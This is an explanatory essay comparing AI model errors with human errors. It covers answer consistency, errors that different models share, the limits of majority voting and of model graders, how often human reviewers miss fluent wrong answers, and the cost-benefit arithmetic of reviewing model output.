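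Rabanser and colleagues did not test people, who would have remembered the tasks. An older experiment, *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021), avoided this problem by giving five people altered versions of the same language questions. The people were very consistent, even on several tasks where the models of the time were more accurate. This supports the idea that people are more consistent than models, but the experiment used only 30 questions per task and models that are long out of date.

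Inconsistent answers can also help a user notice errors. When Kalai and colleagues got three different birthdays for one person from DeepSeek-V3, the disagreement showed that at least two were wrong. Schneier and Sanders propose asking a question many times in different words, but this can't expose an error that the model repeats every time.

Averaging the answers of different models may remove little of their error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by small models. In most of its tests, errors had a correlation of about 0.9 between two runs of the same model and about 0.6 between two different models. In one test, averaging the estimates of different models did not reduce their shared bias, whereas independent biases would have shrunk by a factor of nearly four.

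### When two judges make the same mistake

Suppose two judges each get 10% of 1,000 cases wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 1% of the cases, or 10. If the second judge is also wrong on 60% of the cases the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 6%, or 60 cases. Each judge's error rate is still 10%, but the second judge now misses six times as many of the first one's errors.

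*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they did so about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

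This 60% is a share of the cases that both models got wrong, unlike the 60% in the example. It matters because two different wrong answers at least reveal a disagreement. If the two judges choose the same wrong option in 60% of the 60 cases, 36 errors pass with both judges in agreement. If the judges erred independently and chose at random among three wrong options, only about three would.

Kim and colleagues found more shared errors between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, second opinions from other models will lose value as models improve. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case. On average, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single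 model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote had no way to tell which one. Similarly, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports near-perfect scores, with different model families giving identical wrong answers on the hardest questions. (Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key.)

Evidence is mixed on whether people's errors are more independent than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. But the human range comes from another study, so this is a separate-rate comparison. In the video test, people agreed with each other more than the models did, on 95% of the clips compared with 72% to 77%. Agreement includes shared correct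 answers, so it doesn't measure shared errors alone, but the result is a reason not to assume that people always bring different opinions.

The contrast is stronger when many people are compared with many copies of one model. A hundred clerks will each have slightly different bad habits, while a hundred copies of a model will mostly fail on the same cases. A customer who gets a wrong answer from one clerk can ask another, but asking another copy of the model is much less likely to help.

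Using different models only partly solves this problem. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. Some of the agreement is correct, since an applicant who suits none of the jobs should be near the bottom of every list. But an applicant whom all the models wrongly rank low also gets no interviews.

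### How often people notice

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also showed people the models' answers and asked whether each was correct, incorrect or not really an answer. People often accepted wrong answers as correct at nearly every level of difficulty. The exceptions were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, which are simple to verify. People recognized when a question was hard but still accepted many wrong answers to it.

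Most of the participants weren't experts, and an accountant checking a tax calculation should do better. The participants also didn't see answers written by people, so the experiment can't show that machine errors are harder to catch than human ones. A fair test would collect real errors from both, put them in texts of the same style and length, and give them to the same checkers without saying who wrote what. Labels alone could change the result, because checkers may blame the model for a human error, as a physician did in Van Veen and colleagues' study.

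The abductive reasoning study allows a rough estimate of how many errors a checker would miss by solving each problem again. People got 78.8% of the problems right overall, but only 47.8% of those that the model DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, slightly worse than guessing. A checker who relied on their own answer would therefore have missed about half of the model's errors, not the 21% that people's overall accuracy would suggest, because people and models found the same problems hard. Checking should work better on the ARC puzzles, where the correlation was weaker, because a person who fails on different problems from the model can catch more of its mistakes.

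Another model may be an even worse checker. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark another's, wrong answers that both models chose counted as right. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the marker, especially those from the same company. Models aren't yet dependable at finding people's errors, either. When Iwamoto and colleagues planted typical human errors in newspaper articles, GPT-5.4 identified the wrong words with an F1 score of only 52%.

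Fluent writing seems to make errors harder to catch. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate answers from several chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and let well-written wrong answers pass. They also confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance. When a person writes badly about a subject they don't know well, the bad writing gives readers a clue that there may be errors, which a chatbot's fluent answer doesn't. But the study had no human-written answers for comparison, and readers may miss just as many errors from a confident, articulate colleague.

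Expressions of uncertainty can also mislead. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that language models assign higher probabilities to such phrases than people do, perhaps especially to negative ones. So if a chatbot writes that side effects are unlikely, a patient may think the risk is lower than the model's own estimate.

The text that reasoning models write before answering may contain more useful warning signs. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that when models tried the same ARC puzzle repeatedly, their failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. People showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because those who failed had given up early. Among model attempts of similar length, the failed ones also contained more hedging. However, on a test of reasoning about relations, successful attempts were longer, so a checker would have to learn how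 length relates to failure on each kind of task.

### The cost of checking

Checking also takes time. In an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people, cited by Rabanser and colleagues, the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of verifying answers. In GDPval, reviewing a model's work cost nearly a quarter as much as having an expert do the task.

Checking a model's answers is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs. Suppose a firm's model gets 5% of its answers wrong, a reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each error that reaches a customer costs $100. Reviewing an answer then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $100 = $3 on average, so it is worth doing at $2 per answer. If a new model gets only 2% wrong, reviewing saves $1.20 per answer, and a firm that wants to save money will stop. Its customers will then get as many wrong answers as before, because the reviewer missed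 40% of the old model's errors, and 5% × 40% = 2%.

The firm could instead review only the answers most likely to be wrong, as the supervisor in the insurance example did with the clerk's flood claims. To do this, it must be able to identify those answers, and models' confidence is not always a reliable guide. Rabanser and colleagues found that confidence had become a better guide on the customer service tasks but not on the assistant ones, and *CogBattery* (2026) reports that it separates right answers from wrong ones less well in models than in people.

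### The errors that remain

What matters to the people who use the work is the rate of errors left after checking:

errors remaining = error rate × share of errors missed

Suppose a person gets 5% of answers wrong and a model gets only 3% wrong, but the model's errors are harder to spot. A reviewer misses 30% of the person's errors and 60% of the model's, and corrects the rest without adding new ones. After review, 1.5% of the person's answers and 1.8% of the model's are still wrong. With these initial error rates, the model's work has more errors after review whenever the reviewer misses its errors more than 5/3 times as often as the person's.

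When some errors are easier to notice than others, the same calculation can be done for each kind and the results added together. Suppose the model's 3% error rate consists of 1% absurd errors, of which the reviewer misses 10%, and 2% plausible errors, of which the reviewer misses 85%. After checking, absurd errors contribute 0.1% to the error rate and plausible ones 1.7%, for a total of 1.8%. Eliminating every absurd error would reduce the model's error rate by a third, but would reduce the rate after checking only from 1.8% to 1.7%. The bizarre mistakes that Cappelen and Dever discuss, and that attract the most attention, may therefore matter less to a firm than plausible ones, as long as someone checks the work.

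If nobody reads the model's output, every error gets through, including the absurd ones. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working alone.
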